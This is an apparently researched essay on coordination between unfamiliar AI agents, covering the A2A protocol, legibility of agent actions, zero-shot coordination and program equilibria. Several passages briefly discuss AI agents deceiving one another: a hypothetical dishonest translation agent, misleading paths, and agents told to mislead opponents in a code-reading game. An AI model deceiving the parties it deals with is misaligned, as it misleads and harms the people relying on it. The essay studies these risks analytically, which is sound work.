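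A task can also stop partway. If the translation agent needs the company's private glossary, for example, it changes the task's state to "authorization required" and explains why. The purchasing agent can then agree, refuse or pass the request to whoever it works for. Changing the state doesn't itself authorise anything. Ghumare adds that passwords and keys should be sent through a separate channel, because every agent along the chain could read them if they were in the messages.

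The errors are standard too. If the translation agent can't read the contract's file type, it returns a specific error instead of staying silent or writing an apology. It gives the same "not found" error for tasks that don't exist and tasks the requester has no right to see, so a competitor can't discover the firm's jobs by guessing task numbers.

A2A allows the same notification to arrive twice, so a purchasing agent that pays on every "completed" notice could pay twice. A request to cancel a task may fail. A finished task accepts no further messages, so if the penalty clause is wrong, the purchasing agent has to open a new task to report the error.

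"Completed" is also just the translation agent's own report. A2A has no state to show that the customer has checked the work or that the translation agent owes a translation by 8 a.m. The agents can write such terms in their messages, but the protocol doesn't track them as Singh's commitments would.

### Tools, payments and directories

Several other protocols cover tasks that A2A does not. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The purchasing agent would use A2A to hire the translation agent, which might then use MCP to look up a term in a legal dictionary. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) runs alongside A2A and handles authorisation to pay.

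Discovery is less settled because A2A has no standard registry, so a purchasing agent that doesn't already know a translation firm's domain has to find it through someone's catalogue. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes the NANDA index to fill this gap. Each agent has a signed record of at most 120 bytes, which points to a longer document called AgentFacts. This document lists the agent's current addresses and capabilities, and the agent can update it without changing the index. Raskar and colleagues acknowledge that the record is too small for detailed searches, so finding "a Korean contract translator, available tonight" would require another service.

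Raskar and colleagues want AgentFacts to differ from an agent card by having issuers such as companies, consortia or certification bodies sign statements about an agent's capabilities, with some of these credentials lasting less than five minutes. An auditor, rather than the firm itself, would then vouch for a claim such as "certified legal translator". The paper presents an architecture and prototypes but no evidence that audited claims predict good work.

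The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) aims to be more decentralised. Agents identify themselves with decentralized identifiers and find each other without one company's directory. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) discusses ANP alongside MCP and A2A in a survey of thirty years of attempts to connect agents. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, adds public registries for agents' identities and records.

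### Who runs A2A, and who uses it

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects, and IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August 2025. Version 1.0, the first stable version, came out in March 2026. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation has more than 250 members, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

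The adoption figures come from A2A's backers. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 supporting organisations, while Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) counts over 100 technology companies in the same month. Neither figure shows how many tasks agents exchange, or how many of those exchanges are between agents unknown to each other.

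The named deployments are more informative. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps, and that Tencent's WeChat uses it to let phone assistants start messages and calls. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms. These examples are good evidence that A2A works for connecting agents. But Huawei and Tencent know each other and can settle problems by phone, whereas the purchasing agent has never dealt with the translation firm.

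The web's main standards bodies are working on narrower problems. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic protocols, one group is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, notes that nothing enforces these preferences or checks whether anyone respects them. A second group, Web Bot Auth, is developing cryptographic authentication for automated programs that visit websites. Flanagan also finds less direct duplication between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) than one might expect. The W3C has a community group on agent protocols, but the reports of such groups are not W3C standards.

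### Fixed standards or negotiated ones

A fixed standard reduces integration work. If 50 companies each want to deal with the same 40 translation firms, they would need 2,000 custom connections. With one standard, each company and firm implements it once, for 90 implementations in total. Outsiders can also test compliance with a standard. A2A has a public inspection tool that shows an agent's raw messages beside a list of errors, and a kit that tests whether implementations in different programming languages work together.

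Fixed standards are hard to change, though. Version 1.0 of A2A changed the message format so much that software written for version 0.3 could not read it without a compatibility mode. For example, the label for a job in progress changed from "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". The official JavaScript toolkit did not reach general release for version 1.0 until July 2026, four months after the specification. Servers also treat a client that omits its version as a 0.3 client, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation.

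Language models make another approach possible, because they can read a description of a format that nobody programmed them to use. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposed this approach in a system called Agora. Two agents begin in ordinary language. If they expect to repeat an exchange, one proposes a "protocol document", a text that describes the message format, and they refer to it afterwards by its hash. Each agent's model then writes a short program to handle those messages, so later exchanges don't need the model. Rare or unusual requests stay in ordinary language.

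In a simulated network of 100 agents, Agora cost about a fifth as much as using ordinary language for everything. The saving depends on agents repeating similar exchanges. Suppose an exchange in ordinary language costs 2 cents in model fees, while agreeing on a format and writing the programs costs 10 cents and makes later exchanges almost free. The agents break even after five exchanges, so negotiating a format isn't worthwhile for a single contract. The simulation compared Agora with ordinary language, not with a ready-made standard, which has no negotiation cost.

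The experiment measured cost and doesn't show what happens when the agents' interests conflict. A dishonest translation agent could propose a format in which "delivered" means only that it has sent some file, and the purchasing agent's model might accept the format. A standard that many people have examined gives some protection against this.

Fixed standards and negotiated protocols can work together. Agora needs a small fixed standard for exchanging protocol documents, and ANP includes a layer in which agents negotiate how to communicate. When agents don't know each other, it seems sensible to standardize identification, task states, errors and basic payment terms, and to let the agents negotiate the details of the work. This is close to what Singh wanted, provided that the negotiated messages state who owes what.

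### When both agents follow the protocol and still misunderstand

Suppose the company is in London, the translation firm is in New York, and both agents agree on "delivery by 8 a.m." without naming a time zone. The translation arrives at 8 a.m. New York time, which is 1 p.m. in London. Every message is valid and the task ends as "completed", but the company misses its deadline.

A skill on an A2A agent card consists of a name, a description, tags and examples, with no shared definition of what they mean. As Ghumare points out, matching a task to an agent therefore still takes a language model's judgement or a handwritten table. In a Linux Foundation announcement, Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, calls A2A the "syntactic layer" and regards richer semantics as work still to come. His description fits the card better than the "common semantic model" with which the foundation credits A2A.

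Petrova and colleagues trace how agent systems have established meaning over time. FIPA's generation built it into the agent platform. The Semantic Web, a later project to label online data so that machines could interpret it, put meaning in the data itself, but people found it hard to agree on definitions, and the labels took a lot of work to write. Today's protocols leave interpretation to the language model. This takes far less work, and models usually infer the right meaning, but two models can interpret the same message differently without either detecting the mismatch.

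Direct evidence comes mainly from agents that one team built to work together. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied logs from several popular multi-agent systems and found agents that failed to ask for clarification, withheld information their partners needed or ignored what their partners had told them. These failures occurred even though the agents could read each other's messages. The study doesn't give a failure rate for strangers using A2A, but strangers have less shared background, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

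The purchasing agent can reduce the risk with little effort by restating the deal before it pays: Korean to English, all annexes included, certified, delivered by 8 a.m. London time, for $200. If the translation agent understood the deal differently, it can object then. If it doesn't object, the message log at least shows what it agreed to.

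## Acting so that others can read and predict the action

Restating the deal gets the translation agent to agree to specific wording, but the purchasing agent can learn more from what the translation agent does next. If the purchasing agent already knows the translation agent's goal, it can check each step against what it expected. Otherwise, it has to infer the goal from the steps. Most of the theory comes from robotics, where a person watches a mechanical arm and tries to tell which object it will pick up.

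### From goal to action, and from action to goal

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two easily confused properties. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early and with confidence. For example, your friends expect your diary to be in your usual scrawl, so the scrawl is predictable, but they may not be able to read it.

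Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for each property. Predictability depends only on cost:

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−*C*(ξ)).

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the whole path, and *C*(ξ) is its cost by whatever standard the observer expects the robot to follow, such as length. The exponential turns a cost of zero into a score of 1 and higher costs into scores closer to 0. Legibility tracks what the observer believes along the way:

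Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(*G*\* | ξ up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*.

*G*\* is the true goal, and P(*G*\* | ξ up to *t*) is the probability the observer assigns to it after watching the path until time *t*. The weight *f*(*t*) is larger for early moments, for example *T* − *t* for a path that lasts until time *T*. The score is therefore a weighted average of the observer's belief in the true goal, so an early hint raises the score more than a late one.

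The formula still needs the observer's belief. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects efficient movement and applies Bayes' rule:

P(*G* | ξ up to *t*) = (1/*Z*) × P(*G*) × exp(−[*C*(ξ up to *t*) + *V*<sub>*G*</sub>(*Q*) − *V*<sub>*G*</sub>(*S*)]).

P(*G*) is the probability the observer gave goal *G* before any movement. *S* is the starting point, *Q* is the point reached so far, and *V*<sub>*G*</sub> is the cost of the lowest-cost path from a point to *G*. *Z* makes the probabilities of all the goals sum to 1. The term in square brackets is the extra cost of reaching *G* by this path instead of the best one. A goal becomes less likely as its extra cost rises.

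### A grid with two goals

Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0) on a grid and is heading for (2, 4). An observer thinks the goal is equally likely to be (−2, 4) or (2, 4). Each step has length 1 and diagonal steps aren't allowed, so both goals are six steps away.

If the agent takes two steps up, it reaches (0, 2), which is four steps from either goal. This means 2 + 4 − 6 = 0 extra steps for both goals, so the observer still gives each a probability of 0.5. If the agent takes two steps right instead, it reaches (2, 0), which is four steps from the right-hand goal, so that goal still has no extra steps. The left-hand goal is now eight steps away, which means 2 + 8 − 6 = 4 extra steps. The observer now gives the right-hand goal a probability of 1 / (1 + e<sup>−4</sup>), or about 0.98.

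| Route to the right-hand goal | Belief after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 5 steps | Total steps | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four up, then two right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 6 | 0.52 |
| Two right, then four up | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 6 | 0.82 |

The last column sums the beliefs from the start, weighting the belief at step *t* by 6 − *t*. Both routes have the same predictability score because each takes six steps, but one reveals the goal immediately, so here the agent can be more legible without being less predictable.

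The 0.98 depends on how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. If each step counted for only 0.5 in the formula, the observer's confidence would be about 0.88 after the same two steps.

### When a clear path costs more

An agent has to give up some efficiency to be legible when only one route is the most efficient and the start of that route also suits another goal. Suppose the agent can now move in any direction and efficiency is measured by distance. The direct line to the right-hand goal is about 4.47 units long, while going right and then up is still 6, about a third more. After 2 units of travel, the observer's belief that the agent is heading for the right-hand goal is 0.84 on the detour and 0.76 on the direct line, a small gain for so much extra distance. The gain grows when the goals are close together, because the direct line then gives the observer almost no evidence of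 which one the agent wants. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses two adjacent targets to show that an efficient path can be ambiguous.

An observer who already knows the goal learns nothing from the detour and may wonder what the agent is doing. In the model, such an observer considers the detour only about a fifth as likely as the direct line. Exaggeration also can't help when a goal lies between two others, because any bend away from one neighbour points toward the other. In that case the direct path is also the most legible.

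The formulas assume that the agent isn't trying to mislead anyone. A dishonest agent that wants the left-hand goal could start by going right. On the original grid, it would then need ten steps instead of six, while the same move adds no steps for an honest agent. Spence's signals depend on this kind of difference, so the move is believable as long as fooling the observer is worth less to the dishonest agent than avoiding four extra steps.

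The translation agent has a similar choice about the order of its work. An honest agent has to translate every page anyway, so starting with the penalty clause and sending it over early adds almost no work. An agent that means to keep the fee and vanish would have to do some translation it could otherwise skip. This difference in effort is small if a cheap model can produce a fluent page in seconds, and the early page only helps a purchasing agent that can judge the translation.

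### What people made of the robots

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the formulas on 432 people recruited online. Participants watched videos in which a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for one of two nearby objects. Some participants pictured the path they expected, then rated how well the actual path matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

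People read the more legible paths faster and more accurately. Those paths averaged 6.75 on a score that rewarded early correct guesses, compared with 5.73 for the more predictable paths and 2.5 for random guessing, though the effect size was small. The predictability formula worked for the dot and the human but failed for the robot HERB, whose supposedly predictable path surprised people at least as much as the legible one. The researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, and all five imagined a different path. One thought its hand was too big to reach straight in, and another expected it to move one joint at a time.

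This seriously limits the theory, because *C* is in the observer's mind and an agent can only guess it. A stranger's idea of the efficient way to translate a contract may be as hard to guess as the expectations of HERB's audience were.

A follow-up experiment varied how far the dot could stray from the direct path. Legibility rose at first and then levelled off. People who had seen only the first half of the path were less confident about the goal when the path was most exaggerated than when it was moderate, and more of them thought the dot was heading for neither object. The formula has no "neither" option unless somebody adds one. To address this, Dragan and Srinivasa cap the cost of the path and look for the most legible one below the cap.

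The observer also has to see the relevant part of the agent's behavior. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) includes a maze where only one row of squares is visible. If the agent crosses that row on the left, the observer strongly believes it wants the left-hand goal, whatever it did out of sight. With A2A, the purchasing agent likewise sees only what the translation agent sends, so a careful choice of dictionaries won't reassure it unless the messages or files reflect that choice.

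### Leaders and followers

Most tasks involve a series of decisions rather than a single arm movement, so a framework called PoLMDP (Policy Legible Markov Decision Process) scores each action separately. It rates how well the action serves each possible goal and rewards the agent for actions that serve the true goal much better than the other goals. On the grid, with the same cost scale as before, the first step right earns 0.88 and the first step up earns 0.5. The score ignores what happened earlier, which makes it easier to compute. Li reports in *The Legibility Methods in Agent Systems* (2026) that, in online guessing games, PoLMDP raised people's success at guessing an agent's goal from 70% to 85% and cut their average time from 18.2 to 15.7 seconds.

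A detour by one agent can save time for its whole team. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a leader who knows which exit to use and a follower who doesn't. When the leader takes the shortest route, two exits look equally likely for the first five steps, so the follower trails behind and the pair needs 18 moves in total. When the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can cut across, and the pair needs only 16.

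Their training method gives each agent a bonus for making its goal clearer:

*r̃* = *r* + β × Δ*D*.

The ordinary reward is *r*, and *r̃* is the reward the agent learns from. *D* is the distance between the agent's actual goal and what it thinks others believe its goal to be, Δ*D* is how much the last action reduced that distance, and β sets how much weight the reduction gets. An agent might walk in circles, revealing and obscuring its goal to collect the bonus repeatedly. Liu and colleagues argue that a full circle earns nothing if the observer always holds the same belief when the agent is in the same place. This is true only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With a discount of 10% per step, an agent that gains 1 unit of clarity and loses it on the next step keeps 0.1. A small β and a penalty for every move should make this harmless in practice.

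The main test was a maze of 10 by 16 squares with four exits. Both agents received a reward of 1 for finishing together at the right exit and lost 0.1 per move. Liu and colleagues compared their method with five established ones, including agents that learn independently and agents that learn a shared estimate of the team's results. One of the five never learned the task, probably because it suits continuous movement better than a grid. According to Li, the method's average reward was 89% higher than that of independent learners, and followers inferred the right exit 98% of the time. The 98% figure is more useful because ten moves cancel the reward for finishing, so the total can be close to zero or negative, which makes a percentage gain hard to interpret.

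In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) ran a cleaner comparison using PoLMDP. A leader and a follower had to collect six food items in an order only the leader knew, and picking up each item took both agents. The leader was either efficient or legible, while the follower behaved the same way throughout. The researchers ran 250 simulations with each kind of leader on each of seven grid sizes.

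Teams with the legible leader finished significantly faster on five of the seven grids. On the other two, they took about 38 steps instead of 39 and 54 instead of 55. Followers worked out the next item up to one step sooner on the smaller grids and roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner on the three largest. This gain is reported as significant on every grid, but the p-value for the smallest grid is 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

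In a second game, two hunters had to catch seven prey. On a 10 by 10 grid, the legible leader's team needed about 90 steps and the efficient leader's team about 113. On the larger grids there was no real difference. Faria and colleagues suggest that openness may give opponents time to organise. That may well be true in general, but this game doesn't test it, because the prey ran from the nearest danger and didn't try to guess the hunters' plans. The game does show that a roundabout approach can waste time when the target is moving.

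The translation deal is closer to a game against thinking opponents. If the purchasing agent makes it obvious that it needs the contract by 8 a.m. at any price, the translation agent learns what the purchasing agent wants and also how much it can charge. The purchasing agent should be clear about the deadline and the file format, but less open about its budget.

### Why agents trained together fail with strangers

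Legible action depends on the observer interpreting it as expected. Agents that learn together can meet this condition by accident. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, and the copies adjust to each other until they succeed. If several solutions work equally well, the copies settle on one arbitrarily, and a newcomer has no way of knowing which one they chose.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues used a simple game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) to show how agents trained by self-play can fail to coordinate with agents from other training runs. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair trained together by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 every time. Two agents from separate training runs have each settled on one of the nine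 arbitrarily, so they match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average.

Other-Play randomly relabels the partner's version of the game during training. The agents look for a strategy that maximises

E<sub>φ</sub>[*J*(π<sub>1</sub>, φ(π<sub>2</sub>))],

where π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> are the two players' strategies, *J* is the payoff they earn together, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as swapping two of the levers that pay 1. E<sub>φ</sub> is the average over all such relabellings. A habit of pulling "the third lever" no longer works, because the partner's third lever could be any of the nine. The lever that pays 0.9 is the only one the agents can always tell apart, so both learn to pull it. They give up 0.1 with familiar partners and gain about 0.79 with strangers who trained the same way.

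Agents face a similar choice when they write dates. An American agent and a British one will read "03/04" differently, and neither reading is better. "3 April" is a little longer, but both agents will read it the same way.

Other-Play requires knowing which relabellings leave the game unchanged, which is easy for levers and much harder for contract work. It also assumes that the stranger reasons in the same way, but a partner that has always pulled the third lever will keep pulling it. If all ten levers paid 1, nothing would single one out, and the agents would need a convention from elsewhere, such as one that had already spread through a population.

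### High scores without cooperation

Another remedy is to train an agent with many different partners, in the hope that a new partner will resemble one of them. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) tested four leading methods of this kind (FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE) in Overcooked, a cooking game where two players put onions in a pot and serve the soup. Each method first creates a varied set of partners through self-play, then trains the final agent with them.

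The usual measure of success in this game is the pair's score. Biswas and colleagues also counted useful handovers, where one player's action makes the other's next action possible and the object ends up in a finished soup. For example, putting an onion on the counter for a partner who then cooks it counts, but passing an onion back and forth does not.

In the first test, the agents played with a scripted partner that kept placing onions on the counter, in a kitchen where either player could also make soup alone. The COLE agent left 89% of these onions unused. The HSP and FCP agents left all of them unused and earned no points. The COLE team earned 36 points with 0.6 useful handovers per game, compared with the roughly 4.4 handovers that full cooperation would have produced.

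The researchers then recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot. Players could work alone in one kitchen, but the other separated them so that neither could make soup without the other's help.

| Agent | Solo work possible: points | Useful handovers | Human offers unused | Cooperation required: points | Useful handovers | Human offers unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
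| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

Where solo work was possible, scores barely correlated with useful handovers (0.19, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A good score could mean that the human had done most of the work. Where cooperation was required, the correlation was 0.81, but this was almost inevitable because no soup could be delivered without handovers.

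When two cooks work faster separately, it is sensible for them to make few handovers and to ignore an onion left on the counter. The scripted test is better evidence of a problem, because two of the agents failed completely with a partner that followed a simple, fixed plan. In preliminary training runs, a bonus for useful handovers produced more of them without lowering the score much, so the weakness may come from how the agents were rewarded rather than from a deeper limit.

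A translation agent's finished jobs could mislead a purchasing agent in the same way, because the jobs would have ended well even if earlier customers had rewritten half the text themselves.

### How far this applies to language models

The agents in these experiments learned a single game from scratch. Language models start with many human conventions, which should help them work with strangers. Agashe, Fan and colleagues found some support for this in *LLM-Coordination* (2025). Agents built on GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, did better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained by self-play, although the models had trouble reasoning about what a partner knew or intended.

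Agents that share a set of conventions can still clash, as Hammond and colleagues' driving agents did. Those agents were copies of one model, so the purchasing agent can't assume it understands the translation agent just because both run on the same model.

The predictability formula is also harder to apply. The cost of a path on a grid is easy to work out, but nobody has a reliable cost for each sentence an agent might write. An observer can instead assign probabilities to the agent's possible next steps and compare them with what the agent does. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) scores robots this way, averaging the logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to each step the robot took. If the purchasing agent gave 90% to each of the translation agent's first three steps, the average would be −0.11, close to the perfect score of 0. If it had given the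 third step only 1%, the average would fall to −1.61. One very unexpected step outweighs several ordinary ones, which seems right because that step might be serious, such as sending the contract to a stranger.

Language models are hard to predict in a way that robot arms aren't, because their choices can change with the wording of a request. In an extreme case, Sclar, Choi and colleagues found that changes in formatting alone moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from Meta, by up to 76 percentage points (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, 2023). Current models are probably much steadier, and accuracy on test questions isn't the same as conduct in a negotiation. But even a milder sensitivity would limit how well anyone could predict an agent.

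Suppose the translation agent accepts late changes 90% of the time when the customer calls them "corrections" and 30% of the time when the customer calls them "revisions". Customers use the two words equally often. An observer who knows only the average of 60% will always predict "yes" and be wrong 40% of the time. One who knows about the wording will be wrong 20% of the time. The purchasing agent can check for sensitivity to wording with little effort by asking for the same quote in two or three different wordings before it commits. If the price moves from $200 to $260, it has learned that the translation agent's quotes depend on wording, which no card would have shown.

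Models may also be worse at predicting each other than at predicting themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to answer questions about what they would do in hypothetical situations, such as whether they would choose a short-term or long-term option. A model predicted its own answers better than a different model did, even when the other model had been trained on records of those answers. The advantage held only for simple tasks.

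If that result extends to working agents, the translation agent could forecast its own simple choices more accurately than the purchasing agent could by watching it. But a forecast such as "I'll finish the job if you pay first" is still cheap talk, and the purchasing agent can rely on it more when it can inspect the rule that produces the choice.

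## Showing the decision rule to the other side

The purchasing agent can watch the translation agent closely and still be wrong about its next choice. If the purchasing agent could read the rule that will produce that choice, it could base its own decision on the rule, and the translation agent would have to consider this when choosing its rule. Game theorists have worked out how much cooperation this makes possible between two strangers in a prisoner's dilemma.

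### Programs that read each other

Suppose each agent gives a neutral service a short program to decide on the agent's behalf. The service lets each program read the other's code, runs both, and carries out their decisions. Each program can cooperate or defect, meaning cheat. As in the payment table, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

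The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004 and called their solution a program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither party could do better by changing only its own program. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with Tennenholtz's example, now known as CliqueBot. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

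If both sides submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If the translation firm submits any other program, the purchasing agent's CliqueBot defects, and the firm gets at most 1. Neither side gains by switching, even though the two meet only once and no court or reputation backs the deal. In the ordinary game, a player who switches to defection still benefits from the other's cooperation, but here the other side's CliqueBot detects the switch and defects too.

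*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the identical-code rule to work from 1984, which predates Tennenholtz's paper. Readable code doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text. Suppose a programmer at the translation firm renames a variable. The program behaves exactly as before, but the purchasing agent's CliqueBot no longer finds a match and defects, so each side's payoff drops from 2 to 1. Two firms that have never spoken are very unlikely to write the same file character for character. They could both download a standard file, but they would have to agree on which one, and every update would have to reach everyone at once.

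### Cooperation by proof

One repair is to check what the other program does instead of how its programmer wrote it, so that renaming a variable no longer matters. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) developed this approach using mathematical logic. Its best-known program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot can't be exploited as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate back.

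It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each seems to need a proof about the other, which needs a proof about the first, and so on forever. A result from 1955 called Löb's theorem resolves this, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument:

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot."
2. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Anyone can confirm this from FairBot's code, so the proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true."
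3. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists, so both FairBots find it and cooperate.

A real program can't search for proofs forever, so Andrew Critch and colleagues studied DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which considers only proofs up to a fixed length. Two DupocBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

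The method is a long way from practical use. Duclaux and colleagues describe the search for proofs as computationally impractical, so they worked out what such programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them. They needed about 159,000 lines of code, most of it written by language-model agents, to put the theory and the results for a small collection of programs, each only a few lines long, into machine-checkable form. Nobody knows how to prove that a translation agent built on a large language model will do good work once paid.

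### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also run the other's code to determine what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions the convention of treating a program that never finishes as defecting. If the service followed this convention, both sides would get 1.

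Caspar Oesterheld's solution, published in 2019, was a program called the ε-grounded FairBot. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes it, with a small probability ε the FairBot cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies that program's choice.

Suppose two such programs meet and ε is 0.1. Each run has a 10% chance of cooperating outright, so the chain of simulations lasts ten runs on average, including the first. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the choice of the one it simulated, back to the first. So both programs always cooperate and get 2 each.

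A program that always defects against an ε-grounded FairBot gets 3 when the FairBot cooperates outright and 1 when the FairBot simulates it first. Its expected payoff is

3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

When ε is 0.1, a program that always defects gets 1.2, compared with 2 if it always cooperates. Cooperating is better whenever ε is below 0.5, and the two are equal at 0.5. Defecting only some of the time is also worse than always cooperating when ε is below 0.5. A program that cooperates with probability *q* gets 1 + 2ε + *q*(1 − 2ε), which for these values of ε rises with *q* and reaches 2 when *q* is 1.

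Because it sometimes cooperates unconditionally, the FairBot gets 0.9 instead of 1 against a constant defector when ε is 0.1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains of simulations longer, averaging 100 runs when ε is 0.01. The method also gets harder with more parties. If three programs each simulate the other two, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. This is more than one for any ε below 0.5, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

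### Language models that read and write code

Language models can predict what a program will do from its code, without a formal proof. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this with SPARC, a set of 239 programs from a public library that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Given a program's code, the model had to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated.

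The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and class names. When they replaced nearly every name in the code with random characters, its accuracy fell only to 84%, so it was mostly following the logic instead of the names. Asking a model to reason step by step helped a great deal, raising Mistral Small's accuracy from 40% to 80% on the original code. All the models did worse on programs that made random choices.

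These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better, but even 88% accuracy is useful. If a reader were that accurate for both honest and dishonest programs, a favourable verdict would raise the 60% starting probability in the urgent translation deal to about 92%, well above the 75% the purchasing agent needs. But a cheat's code would be harder to judge than the library's programs, because nobody wrote those to fool a reader and the models may have seen discussions of them in training.

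The researchers then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write the programs. They told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively and without deception, and others to mislead their opponent wherever it helped. Each pair played ten runs of ten matches, rewriting their programs between matches. Before rewriting, an agent could study the opponent's previous program, and during the match its new program could read the opponent's current one.

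The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a small grid. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. Deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents in either game. Cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used these scores to simulate a population where successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that maximised their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could dominate, so readable code didn't reliably favour honesty.

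The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when there was a history of play to use. This fits the prisoner's dilemma, where simple tit-for-tat rules did well without reading the opponent's code. The purchasing agent has no such history with the translation agent, so the first match is the most relevant to its problem.

### Rules written in prose

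Reading an opponent's source code has worked poorly in practice. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, but the top three entries ignored it and played randomly. Glass proposes writing decision rules in ordinary language instead of code and having a language model interpret them.

In Glass's game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the recipient or takes everything. Each player's strategy is a short document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Glass ran nine strategies against each other and themselves, each in both roles.

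| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Whom it took from | Shares received, out of 9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Those who would share with it | Selfish | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators that aren't "overly generous" | Everyone except Mirror, Conditional cooperator and itself | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Those who would share with an unconditional sharer | Coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish | 7 | 57.7 |
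| Conditional cooperator | Those with norms of reciprocity | Generous, Selfish | 7 | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | Those who seem kind or cooperative | Selfish | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Those whose copies would share with each other | Selfish | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Those whose choice depends on the recipient | Generous, Selfish | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | Everyone | Nobody | 5 | 48.1 |
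| Selfish | Nobody | Everyone | 1 | 40.4 |

Glass assumes that each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before, using the logarithm of 1 plus the amount received. Half the money is worth 3.43 and all of it 4.11. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's payoff by only 0.68 but raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much. Selfish came last because it gained only a little each time it took everything, and only Generous ever shared with it.

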